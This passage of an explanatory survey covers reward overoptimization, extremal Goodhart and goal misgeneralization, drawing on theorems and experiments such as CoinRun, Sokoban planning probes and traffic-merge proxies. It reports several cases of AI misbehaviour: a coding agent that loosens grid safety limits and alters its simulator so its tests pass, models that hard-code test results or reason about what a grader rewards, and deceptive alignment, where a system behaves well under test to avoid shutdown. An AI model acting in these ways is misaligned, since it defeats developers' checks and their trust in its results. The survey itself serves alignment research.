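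Best-of-n and policy gradient barely differ at small divergences. Aouad and colleagues derived a limit of σ√(2K) for a divergence of K nats, which also applies to x in the toy example. There, 5.9 nats can raise the average of x to at most 2.72. Best-of-1,000 reaches 2.62, and a policy gradient that stops at 5.9 nats reaches 2.72.

The fourth row of the table matters most in practice, since developers often combine training and search. Best-of-1,000 helps the starting policy, but after 50 updates it lowers the average true value from 24.75 to 22.4, because training has already brought x to its best value. Whether a search does harm therefore depends on which options it can reach from where it starts, and not only on whether it compares candidates explicitly. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, best-of-n reached the region where the gold score falls, presumably because the initial language model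 produced misleading answers often enough for the search to find them.

### An agent that can reach almost any outcome

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent with very wide reach. The designer's true reward depends on outcomes, and the agent has a proxy for that reward. The agent knows its environment and carries out the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The paper calls an objective consequentialist if it depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them.

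They compare two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best that a policy can achieve if it contains no information about the environment or the true reward. The "primordial value" is the best that a fully informed agent can achieve by maximizing a reward function unrelated to the true one. In the cases that concern them, the contemporary value is much higher than the primordial value. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a random network will fall over and lie still, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce the right images. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V between these baselines.

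Their main theorem gives the least information, in bits, that the proxy must carry about the true reward to keep the agent above the threshold:

bits ≥ D / p.

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability v. The value of v is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward the agent gets in that baseline. If V is 0.5 and v is 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the proxy must carry at least 2.3 billion bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, and Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons.

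Dividing by p accounts for the designer not knowing which outcomes will be possible. A list with one good outcome is no use if the agent cannot bring it about, so the designer needs to convey enough good outcomes for at least one to be possible.

One example from Marklund and colleagues is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. A designer could forbid this trick, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many others to list in advance.

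The theorem makes the strong assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about similar ones. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a reward, but rewards remain independent between groups. Real reward models generalize much more widely, though imperfectly, so the number of bits is not an estimate for any real system. The result also depends on the gap between the baselines. For an agent with wide powers over the world, it is plausible that ignorant behaviour is harmless while most attainable outcomes are bad. This is much less plausible for a program choosing between a thousand summaries of a Reddit post.

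Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting optimization can make a poor proxy useful. They penalize the agent for KL divergence from the best uninformed behaviour. Under what they call Goldilocks' Law, if some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others, then however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some strength of optimization let the agent beat the contemporary value.

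These results concern agents that maximize their proxy. Marklund and colleagues note in their conclusion that developers often train systems by reinforcement learning, stop early and deploy them with frozen parameters. They add that such systems do not explicitly optimize a consequentialist objective in use, but leave open when these systems are safe. Their theorems therefore support the claim that powerful search on a fixed proxy is dangerous, but not the claim that policies without search are safe.

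### Turner's case against searching for high evaluations

Turner stresses that some kinds of search are dangerous. In 2022, he criticized designs in which an actor proposes plans, a grader evaluates them, and developers want the actor to be motivated to find the plans the grader rates most highly. Suppose the goal is to make diamonds, and the grader predicts how many each plan will produce. An actor with that motivation would aim for high predictions instead of diamonds, so it would look for any strange plan that made the grader return an enormous number.

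Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing what his mother would evaluate as working hard. At first they behave alike. As the second child learns more about his mother, he finds more ways to earn a high evaluation without working, and he has reason to use them. Turner thinks that making the grader smarter will not solve this problem, because the actor searches for the grader's mistakes.

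Turner objects to making a high evaluation the purpose of the search, and to treating a search over all possible plans as the ideal that a good agent should approach. His criticism does not apply to every use of evaluation. A developer can grade an agent during training without the agent aiming at high grades. A person can also think of three research projects, pick the one that seems best and occasionally choose badly because of a passing mood, but Turner expects the errors in such a small comparison to be modest.

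One critic replied that a capable system must apply strong selection to its plans at some stage. If it considers only three plans, some earlier process must have produced three good ones out of a vast number of possibilities, and that process could also have selected for the wrong thing. Training might make an agent value pictures of diamonds, or clear rocks, because its developers mistakenly rewarded those. The agent could then pursue them as effectively as an actor pursues high grades.

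Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. An agent that loses one of the many influences that make it favour diamonds will miss some opportunities to make them, but it won't start looking for ways to fool itself. He also argued that an agent able to think about its own thinking would avoid plans likely to corrupt its judgement, since they would not produce diamonds.

The critic seems right that counting candidates is not enough. If the toy policy trains for 125 updates, choosing among even three of its outputs will give a value near 11. But Turner identifies a real difference between an agent that uses a score to choose and one that searches for whatever raises the score. Neither side offered experiments, so it is unclear how reliably training could produce the first kind of agent. Turner's criticism supports the part of step 3 that says searching for a high score is hazardous,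 but it does not show that systems without such a search avoid extremes.

### How much a claim about model-free policies covers

Some critics, including the pseudonymous writer gwern, think that Turner's restriction to model-free policies leaves out the most important systems. Gwern argues that capable systems plan, and that researchers long regarded model-free learning as a first step towards systems that do. His main example is AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by using a neural network to guide its search through possible moves.

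Turner replied that reward is not the optimization target even in AlphaZero. The network learns to evaluate positions from the results of past games, and the search mostly uses those evaluations instead of the reward itself. According to gwern, this makes no real difference, because a long enough search reaches the ends of games and replaces the network's estimates with actual results. On this view, the network only stores what a longer search would find. When Go programs of this kind are ahead, they give up territory if doing so makes victory more certain, which suggests that the search optimizes for winning, as the reward does, and not for the territory that usually comes with it.

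This argument works well for board games, where the program knows the rules exactly, so deeper search can correct the value estimate instead of exploiting its errors. The reward for winning is also exactly what the developers want. Another commenter pointed out that most planning isn't like this. An agent that considers inventing a new kind of microscope cannot look up the true reward for an idea it has not tried, so it has to rely on a learned estimate, and it cannot explore enough to make that estimate accurate everywhere.

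A planner's search applies selection pressure to a proxy while the system is in use. If the planner relies on a value estimate, its search can exploit errors in that estimate, and if it searches far enough to do without one, it can still exploit flaws in the reward. The dispute over what AlphaZero "really" optimizes therefore hardly matters for extremal Goodhart.

Search can also shape a policy that does no searching itself. In expert iteration, developers run a search, train the policy to imitate the results, and repeat the process with the improved policy. Suppose they do this with best-of-1,000 in the toy example and the policy keeps its standard deviation of 0.5. Each round raises the mean by about 1.6, so it reaches 5.9 after three rounds and 10.7 after six, where the average true value is about −8. A single best-of-1,000 search was harmless, but repeating the process trains a policy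 that produces harmful extreme values without any further search.

Another of gwern's objections is that model-free training may itself produce a system that optimizes. For example, a network might repeatedly choose between two levers, where only the left one gives a reward. A network without memory learns to choose the left lever, and keeps choosing it if the reward moves to the right lever after training. A network with memory that is trained on many such changes, and sees the rewards it has received, will switch to the right lever after a few unrewarded attempts, even though its weights are frozen. The same model-free algorithm could train both networks.

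This example shows that a frozen policy can respond to reward, but not that it searches. As gwern notes, a simple rule that switches levers after enough failures could produce the same behavior. Stronger evidence would have to come from tasks where simple rules fail, or from examining a network's internals.

### Planning in Sokoban networks

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong move can make a level impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 10 × 10 levels with four boxes. They used a model-free method whose update has the same form as REINFORCE, with a learned value estimate as the baseline. Their best network, DRC(3,3), has three layers with memory and runs them three times before each action, but contains no model of the game and no planning algorithm.

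After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the test levels. A large network without memory solved 96%, and I2A, a network designed to simulate possible futures, solved 84%. Guez and colleagues looked for three signs of planning and found them all in DRC(3,3). It could handle new levels, learn from little data, and do better with more time to compute. They deliberately defined planning by behaviour, so their results don't show what happens inside the network.

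*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported the first evidence of such planning from inside a model-free agent. The researchers trained probes, simple models that read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. They found that a DRC agent represented future moves and that changing these representations could change its actions.

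In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested similar probes on harder levels. They trained their own DRC(3,3), with 1.29 million parameters, on 900,000 levels. The network received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. One probe predicted the direction in which the network would later push a box from each square. It predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy.

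A probe can detect information that a network does not use, so Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the network's activity to change a box's planned direction. On average, the box moved in the new direction in 49% of cases. The network often did not make pushes that would obviously leave a box stuck, so the researchers also counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked without leaving the box stuck. This raised the figure to 82%. Similar edits to the player's predicted path had much less effect, working in 7% of cases on average and 21% in the best case.

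The network also benefited from extra time. Its success rate rose by 4.7% when the researchers showed it the starting position for six additional steps before letting it move, though the benefit fell slightly beyond 16 steps. It sometimes gained time by walking in a circle before making an irreversible move, and its plans changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. So planners and frozen policies are not entirely distinct, since this frozen policy makes better choices when it can do more calculation.

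Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They found a plan that improved over time, but no sign that the network held several plans at once or assigned a value to each. The benefit of thinking time also did not track the number of positions that a standard search algorithm had to examine. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense. It may instead use learned rules to improve a single plan.

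A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), found that many parts of the network's internal state directly represent a tendency to move in a given direction, either soon or later, which helps explain how the network stores its plan. The Sokoban studies show convincingly that model-free training can produce planning. There is much weaker evidence that it produces the kind of search in the table of familiar and unfamiliar plans, which compares many options and keeps the one that scores highest.

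### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examined the network alone, which takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), examined a version with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. This network makes one pass through its layers for each position, without playing out any moves.

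The 2024 study used difficult tactical puzzles with a single best line of play. When the researchers interfered with the network's activity on squares that pieces would move to later in the line, the effect on its choice of the current move was unusually large. They also identified components that carry information from the destination square of the third move to that of the first. The network therefore seems to take later moves into account when choosing the current one.

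This is weaker evidence about model-free training than the Sokoban results. Programs like Leela and AlphaZero train their networks to imitate an explicit search's choice of moves, so the network may have learned look-ahead from that search. The researchers examined only one line of play at a time and did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. They chose positions where look-ahead was especially useful, and note that chess may favour it more than other tasks do.

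Finding look-ahead inside a network does not show that it controls the network's behaviour in every position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the analysis on puzzles whose solutions the network appears to find and then forget. It attributes these failures to learned preferences about moves, which override a look-ahead mechanism that still works.

### Which score a learned search would use

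Even if training produces a search procedure inside a policy, this need not contradict Turner, because the search may have nothing to do with reward. The Sokoban network could be planning how to get boxes onto targets without representing the points it receives for doing so. A learned search uses whatever score training has built into the network, so that score is the proxy at risk of extremal Goodhart.

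Suppose two networks train where x can be at most 2 and the reward is 8x, and both learn to search for the x with the highest internal score. The first network's score is 8x everywhere, while the second's is 8x up to x = 2 and stays at 16 above that. Both choose 2 throughout training and receive the same reward. If x can later go up to 12, the first network will choose 12, but the second gets no higher score by going above 2. A developer can't tell from the reward function which network they have, because the two scores differ only for values of x that never occurred in training.

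A learned search can therefore produce extremal Goodhart in a frozen policy, even if reward is not the policy's objective. It can also turn a small error in a learned objective into a large one, as a planner does with errors in its value estimate. None of the Sokoban or chess studies tested this, and they used tasks where success closely matched what the researchers wanted, so more planning led to better play.

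### Reasoning in language models

The distinction is even less clear for language models that reason at length before answering. Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search is a reasonable test. Under it, a model that writes down three ways to fix a program, predicts what each would do and chooses the most promising one is searching on a very small scale, while a model that works through a proof one step at a time is not searching. A model that tries one approach, judges that it is failing and goes back to try another is an intermediate case, but it probably qualifies because the definition counts partial plans.

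Three candidates are few compared with the thousands a planner might examine. But a model can use the results of one attempt to produce the next, which independent sampling cannot do. In the toy example, the best of 100 independent draws from the starting policy has an x of about 2.3 and a true value of about 17. Suppose a system instead makes ten draws, keeps the one with the highest proxy score, makes ten more around that value, and continues for ten rounds. With the same total of 100 draws and no change to its weights, it reaches an x of about 8.7, where the true value is only about 10. Five more rounds would take x to the limit of 12.

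The danger of long reasoning therefore depends on the score that guides it as well as on its length. A model that revises a program until it thinks the program works is guided by its own judgement, which running the program can correct. A model that reasons about what its grader will reward, as the late o3 checkpoint sometimes did, is guided by a guess about the grader. More time to reason would help it find an answer that the grader overrates, much as a larger n does in best-of-n sampling.

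## Goal misgeneralization and how to tell it from overoptimization

Step 4 is wrong to treat goal misgeneralization as the only failure left when a learned policy goes beyond its tested range, because ordinary policy-gradient training can overoptimize a proxy without any change of situation. But goal misgeneralization does happen, and it is easy to confuse with overoptimization because in both cases a competent system does something its developers did not want.

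### Two definitions

*Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning* defines goal misgeneralization as a failure that occurs when some aspect of a reinforcement learning agent's environment changes after training. The agent still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward, so it gets a low reward. An agent that gets stuck or acts at random also gets a low reward, but Langosco and colleagues call that a failure of capability generalization.

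The paper makes "appears to optimize" precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is trying to reach some goal, or it follows a fixed rule linking observations to actions. The paper calculates how probable the path is under each explanation, averaged over many possible goals or rules. If the reward is low and the goal explanation makes the path more probable than the rule explanation does, the agent has misgeneralized its goal.

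They checked this on a 20 × 20 grid. Some paths led to where the goal had been in training, although it had since moved. These paths had a log probability of −14.1 under the goal explanation and −30 under the fixed-rule explanation, so the goal explanation was almost certainly correct. Other paths wandered at random until they met a memorized route. Their log probabilities were −72 under the goal explanation and −69 under the fixed-rule explanation, which left about a 7% chance that a goal explained the path. The researchers generated all these paths themselves, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. Because the calculation uses only behaviour, a policy can count as misgeneralizing its goal without representing a goal or searching for ways to reach it.

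In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to any learning system and added the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They provisionally count a system as capable if quick tuning, such as a better prompt or a little extra training, would make it achieve that goal.

Suppose a maze agent has learned to seek red objects, and new mazes have blue exits behind doors that it can't open. It walks straight to a red object. This is goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the agent is clearly pursuing something and gets no reward, but Shah and colleagues' definition makes it a capability failure, because the agent could not have reached the exit whatever it was pursuing. Shah and colleagues' added condition seems useful, since a developer can use it to judge whether a better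 goal would have helped.

### The CoinRun experiment

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the right end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still dealt competently with enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

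In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more often than a baseline that just moved right with random jumps, which got it in 55.50%. The trained agent mostly collected coins that happened to be on its way. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Shah and colleagues also replicated the result with a different training algorithm and found that their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible.

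When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for the coin much more often in testing, and more variety in training helped further. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for their agent to find coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent had learned. PPO trains a value estimate alongside the policy, and this estimate was highest when the agent touched the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers then made the wall permeable. A policy that followed the value estimate would have stopped at the wall, but the agent ran through it in all 114 trials. The same training had therefore produced a policy that moved right and a value estimate that assigned high value to walls, and neither had learned about the coin. A planner using this value estimate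 would presumably have stopped at the wall.

These results support Turner's point that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. The agents scored well on a correct reward function but still learned something else.

### Keys and chests

In the other main experiment, an agent moved through a maze with keys and chests. Each key opened one chest, and the agent earned a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key it could find did well. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

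With ten keys and five chests, for example, five of the keys are useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed its inventory.

The learned goal in CoinRun was a location that had always coincided with the coin, whereas here it was collecting keys, a means to the reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned this goal because it comes across keys more often than it opens chests. They expect that proxies are generally learned because they are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they involve simpler features or provide more frequent feedback.

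### What later work found

Both experiments were designed to produce the failure, so they give little evidence of how common it is. Shah and colleagues found one example that nobody had designed. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it sometimes had a partner that knew the order, which it learned to follow. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe its negative rewards throughout.

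*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why good average performance in training is not enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. Suppose a mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is in the top-left corner 99.5% of the time, and scores range from 0 to 1. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.005 on average. Training that only gets within 0.01 of the best possible average may well stop at this policy, which could lose nearly the full score in mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The paper's theorem shows that training can end this way, but not how often it will.

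They propose training against an adversary that chooses the mazes where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible score. An adversary facing the corner-seeking policy would put the cheese elsewhere, making the shortfall far larger than 0.01. They prove that a policy within 0.01 of the best possible result against such an adversary is also within 0.01 of optimal for any mixture of these mazes. In grid-world experiments, policies trained with existing methods of this kind misgeneralized less than those trained the standard way, but still did so sometimes. The method also relies on the reward being correct in the unusual mazes.

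A developer may not be able to get rewards in unusual situations. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used feedback from GPT-4 instead. They gave it an agent's paths through mazes with the cheese near one corner, and in 80% of queries its output identified that the location and the cheese were indistinguishable. They then trained a reward model on GPT-4's preferences between paths in more varied mazes and used it for the rest of the agent's training. The agent generalized better for seven of the ten sizes of region in which they had placed the cheese, but not when the cheese was always in the same place. Armstrong and colleagues had more success with a fixed coin. Their proprietary method proposed two possible reward functions, a person picked the right one, and after further training the agent got the coin in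 71.70% of test levels. Other researchers can't easily check this result because the method is not public.

By 2026, researchers were reproducing goal misgeneralization in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a version of CoinRun in which the correct answer to every biased training question is option A, and the model learns to pursue the answer's position.

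Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a small model that answers as either "Alice" or "Bob". It was tested on two sets of identical questions, one labelled A and the other B. Alice answers set A and refuses set B, while Bob does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on set A raised accuracy there from 0.40 to 0.63 and lowered it on set B from 0.40 to zero, because the model nearly always answered as Alice. The researchers saw the same pattern when each persona gave the letter after the correct one instead of refusing. Refusing is hardly the pursuit of a goal, but this version requires the model to know the correct answer.

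They also analyse an idealized mixture of fixed policies. Policy i has weight wᵢ and average reward rᵢ, and r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture. Training changes the parameter that controls each weight at a rate of

wᵢ (rᵢ − r̄).

Suppose two policies earn the same reward r, for example one that pursues the coin and one that pursues the end of the level. The log of the ratio of their weights then changes at a rate of (w₁ − w₂)(r − r̄). While some worse policy remains in the mixture, r is greater than r̄, so whichever of the two started with more weight gains on the other. This is only a toy model, and the researchers created the personas deliberately. But it suggests that when two goals earn the same reward, the outcome depends heavily on which one the network was already more likely to pursue.

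### Two questions about a failure

To tell goal misgeneralization from overoptimization, a developer can ask two questions about the states in which a system fails:

- Does the reward used in training give a high or a low score there?
- Did selection on the proxy bring the system there, or did something outside it change?

Training reward is typically high in overoptimization, which occurs in states that selection reached, and low in goal misgeneralization, which follows an outside change. Langosco and colleagues likewise note that a system with a badly specified reward scores highly when it misbehaves, while one that has misgeneralized its goal scores poorly.

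| | Selection on a proxy | Outside change |
|---|---|---|
| **High training reward** | Overoptimization, such as overlong summaries | The reward is itself wrong in the new situation |
| **Low training reward** | Search for the wrong learned goal | Goal misgeneralization, such as CoinRun |

A low reward can also mean that the system is no longer competent, so the developer still has to check whether it meets Shah and colleagues' capability condition.

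The training reward also shows whether more training would help. If the reward is low where the system fails, training in those states pushes the system away from the failure, which is why a few varied levels helped so much in CoinRun. If the reward is high there, more training reinforces the failure, and the developer has to correct the reward or stop training earlier.

### Applying the questions

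CoinRun is straightforward. The agent scores nothing at the end of the level, and it fails because the researchers moved the coin.

A well-known boat-racing agent is the opposite case. Its designers wanted it to complete laps quickly and rewarded it for hitting targets along the way. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing. Its training reward was high, and the course had not changed. Early in training, a boat that hit more targets was presumably also getting further round the course, but selection then produced a way of driving that hit more targets without getting further.

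Overoptimization can also push a summarizer into writing overlong summaries that its reward model scores highly and people dislike. Suppose instead that the summarizer trained only on long articles, where three sentences were about right, and it still writes three sentences when users give it one-line messages. If the reward model gives these summaries low scores, the summarizer has learned the wrong goal, which is goal misgeneralization. If the scores are high, the reward model has failed on the new inputs, even though nothing has selected for higher scores since the inputs changed. This second case is neither overoptimization nor goal misgeneralization, and training on more one-line messages would not help until someone had corrected the reward model.

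Hard-coding test results is a case of specification gaming. A coding model that does this passes the tests and earns a high training reward, so training selects the behaviour. Changing the tests can reveal more about what the model has learned. A model that reads the new tests and copies the expected results into its program still earns a high reward. A model that has memorized the old results fails the new tests and earns a low one. If that model could have written a working program, its failure looks more like goal misgeneralization, although a faulty reward produced the behaviour.

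Sometimes nobody knows what reward a behavior would have received in training. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had trained mostly on harmless questions and had learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they might have preferred this answer. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that raters judged such answers inconsistently. A developer could score the answer with the reward model, but that score might also be unreliable if similar questions were rare in training.

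It can also be hard to say what brought a system into unfamiliar states. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid with monsters, where it could also pick up shields for protection. Training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always around. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It reached this unfamiliar state both because it destroyed the monsters and because the researchers had lengthened the game. This still seems to be goal misgeneralization, because the agent had stopped learning and was no longer being selected for higher reward.

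Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that never stopped learning. It earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While it was bad at chopping, getting better always increased its reward, so training made it better until it had cut down nearly every tree and its reward fell almost to zero. They count this as goal misgeneralization, because the agent had learned to chop quickly instead of sustainably. The case also resembles overoptimization, with short-term reward as a proxy for long-term reward. Unlike the policies in Gao and colleagues' experiment, this agent eventually recovered, because the collapse lowered the reward it was training on.

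Deceptive alignment is a different problem, in which a system with an undesired goal behaves well in training and tests so that it will be selected, because it expects its developers to change it or shut it down otherwise. The CoinRun agent reached the coin in training because the coin was where it was already going, and moving the coin exposed its goal at once. A deceptive system might recognize the moved coin as a test and collect it. Shah and colleagues note that such a system and a well-intentioned one would behave identically in training. The two questions can therefore classify its failure only after it acts on its undesired goal, and passing a varied set of tests is weaker evidence about a system that might be able to recognize them.

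### When the reward treats means as ends

In keys and chests, the reward was correct, but the policy came to value a means. The same error can be in the reward function. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an agent that learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a reward function based on human feedback. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, so the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

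Marklund and colleagues trace this to how people judge behaviour. Someone who compares two short clips may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, even if neither has achieved anything yet. A common method of reward learning assumes that people compare only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people instead judge single steps by how promising the next state is, with enough data the learned reward equals each state's long-run value plus a constant. An agent is then rewarded for reaching a promising state as if it had already achieved what that state makes likely.

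Their main example has three states. The agent usually waits a long time in an ordinary state worth 0, passes through a means state worth −1, reaches an end state worth M, and then starts again. It can also stay in the means state indefinitely. Let M be 20 and the average wait be 98 steps. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the means state +1 instead of −1. The table shows the average reward per step.

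| Steps spent at the means each time | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Forever | 1 | −1 |

A policy that passes straight through scores almost the same on the true and learned rewards, so a developer watching it would see little wrong. Selection for the learned reward then favours staying longer, and the policy with the highest learned reward has the lowest possible true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means and ends has this result if M is large enough and the wait is long enough. The theorem covers only their three-state example, but they expect the same problem wherever the end is hard to revisit and the means is easy to repeat.

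The agent on the ladder is a case of overoptimization because it had a high training reward in an unchanged game. An observer might still describe it in the same way as the agent with too many keys, since both had fixated on a means to a goal. But varying the levels would not have helped the ladder agent much unless the learned reward also changed.

### A planner with a biased reward model

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider a planner that has learned both a model of its environment and a reward model. Better predictions of the environment usually make the planner more competent. But if the reward model is systematically biased, better predictions can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the planner pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

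A flight-booking example from Shah and colleagues shows how such a bias can arise from correct data. An assistant learns what Alice likes by watching which flights she books. She dislikes expensive flights, night flights and especially stops, and her score for a flight is

−cost − 5 × stops − 3 × night,

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. In both training examples, she books the only non-stop flight. The assistant's formula, cost − 5 × stops + 2 × night, predicts both choices correctly. Now suppose it can choose between a daytime non-stop flight costing 4 units and a night-time one costing 9. Alice's scores are −4 and −12, but the assistant's are 4 and 11, so it books the flight she would hate. A longer list of non-stop flights would probably make things worse, because the assistant would be more likely to find a very expensive night flight.

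After the flights on offer change, the assistant gets a low score from Alice, the source of its training data, which fits goal misgeneralization. But it found the bad flight by searching for high scores on its own learned formula, which fits overoptimization. Both diagnoses are right because they concern different proxies. Alice's choices and the learned formula are both proxies for what she wants, and the assistant overoptimized only the formula.

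### Is goal misgeneralization a Goodhart effect?

Shah and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, distinguish three objectives: the one designers intend, the one they train on, and the one that best describes what the system does. Specification gaming comes from a gap between the first two, and goal misgeneralization from a gap between the second and third.

Alignment researchers have tried to match such gaps to Garrabrant's four types of Goodhart effect. On one mapping, the circling boat is extremal Goodhart, because the designers' reward stops tracking what they want under selection. Tampering with a reward is causal Goodhart, because the agent changes the proxy by a route that does not affect the goal. The same mapping classes the gap that produces goal misgeneralization as a robustness problem instead. But for a learned search, one can also treat the search's own objective as a proxy for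 the training reward, and all four types, including extremal Goodhart, can then occur again.

CoinRun does not qualify even at that level. The learned proxy is movement to the right, and the agent moved no further right at test than it had in training. Moving right stopped leading to the coin because the researchers moved the coin, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires selection to move the system.

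The keys-and-chests agent is closer to extremal Goodhart. The researchers supplied the extra keys, but the agent's pursuit of keys led it to collect more than it could use. Garrabrant's example of the human taste for sugar has the same structure. Goal misgeneralization and extremal Goodhart overlap here, although Step 4 treats them as alternatives.

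## Failures at higher capability and in new situations

According to step 4, a learned policy that goes beyond its tested range can fail only by goal misgeneralization. But the tested range covers both levels of capability and kinds of situation, and a system can go beyond it in just one of these. A developer can raise only the capability by training a larger network on the same reward in the same environment, or change only the situation by giving a finished policy to a new group of users.

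Failures from higher capability and failures in new situations look different to an evaluator beforehand. As capability rises, the proxy and the true objective improve together at first, so early results look good and keep improving. Before a change of situation, a policy with the wrong goal passes every test that does not distinguish that goal from the intended one, and no trend in the results indicates a problem.

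### Larger networks and an unchanged proxy

The main early evidence on capability comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which reports on policies trained in four simulated environments. In the traffic environment, the policy controls the acceleration of one or a few cars among simulated human drivers, either where a ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one. In the COVID environment, it tightens, relaxes or keeps social distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas, and sees test results but not the true number of infections. In the glucose environment, it gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river.

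For each environment, the researchers defined a true reward and one or more proxies that a designer might plausibly use instead. They trained policies on the proxies with PPO and two other model-free methods, then measured the true reward. They varied capability mainly through network size, changing the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. The table shows how the true reward changed as the networks grew.

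| Environment | How the proxy differed from the true reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
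| COVID | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | An added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk instead of cost of treatment | Yes | No |

The clearest case is the proxy that replaced commute time with average speed. Smaller networks let their car merge from the ramp, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the highway traffic never slowed down. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car merges, all 21 travel at 20 metres per second and cover a kilometre in 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds, while the stopped car takes ten minutes. Stopping the car raises the average speed while it waits from 20 to 23.8 metres per second, but it also raises the average commute from 50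 seconds to 67.

This fits extremal Goodhart well. Average speed is a good guide to commute time as long as every car keeps moving, but selection on speed led the larger networks to a state where one car stopped. The networks used no planning or run-time search, and they failed in the environment they had trained in.

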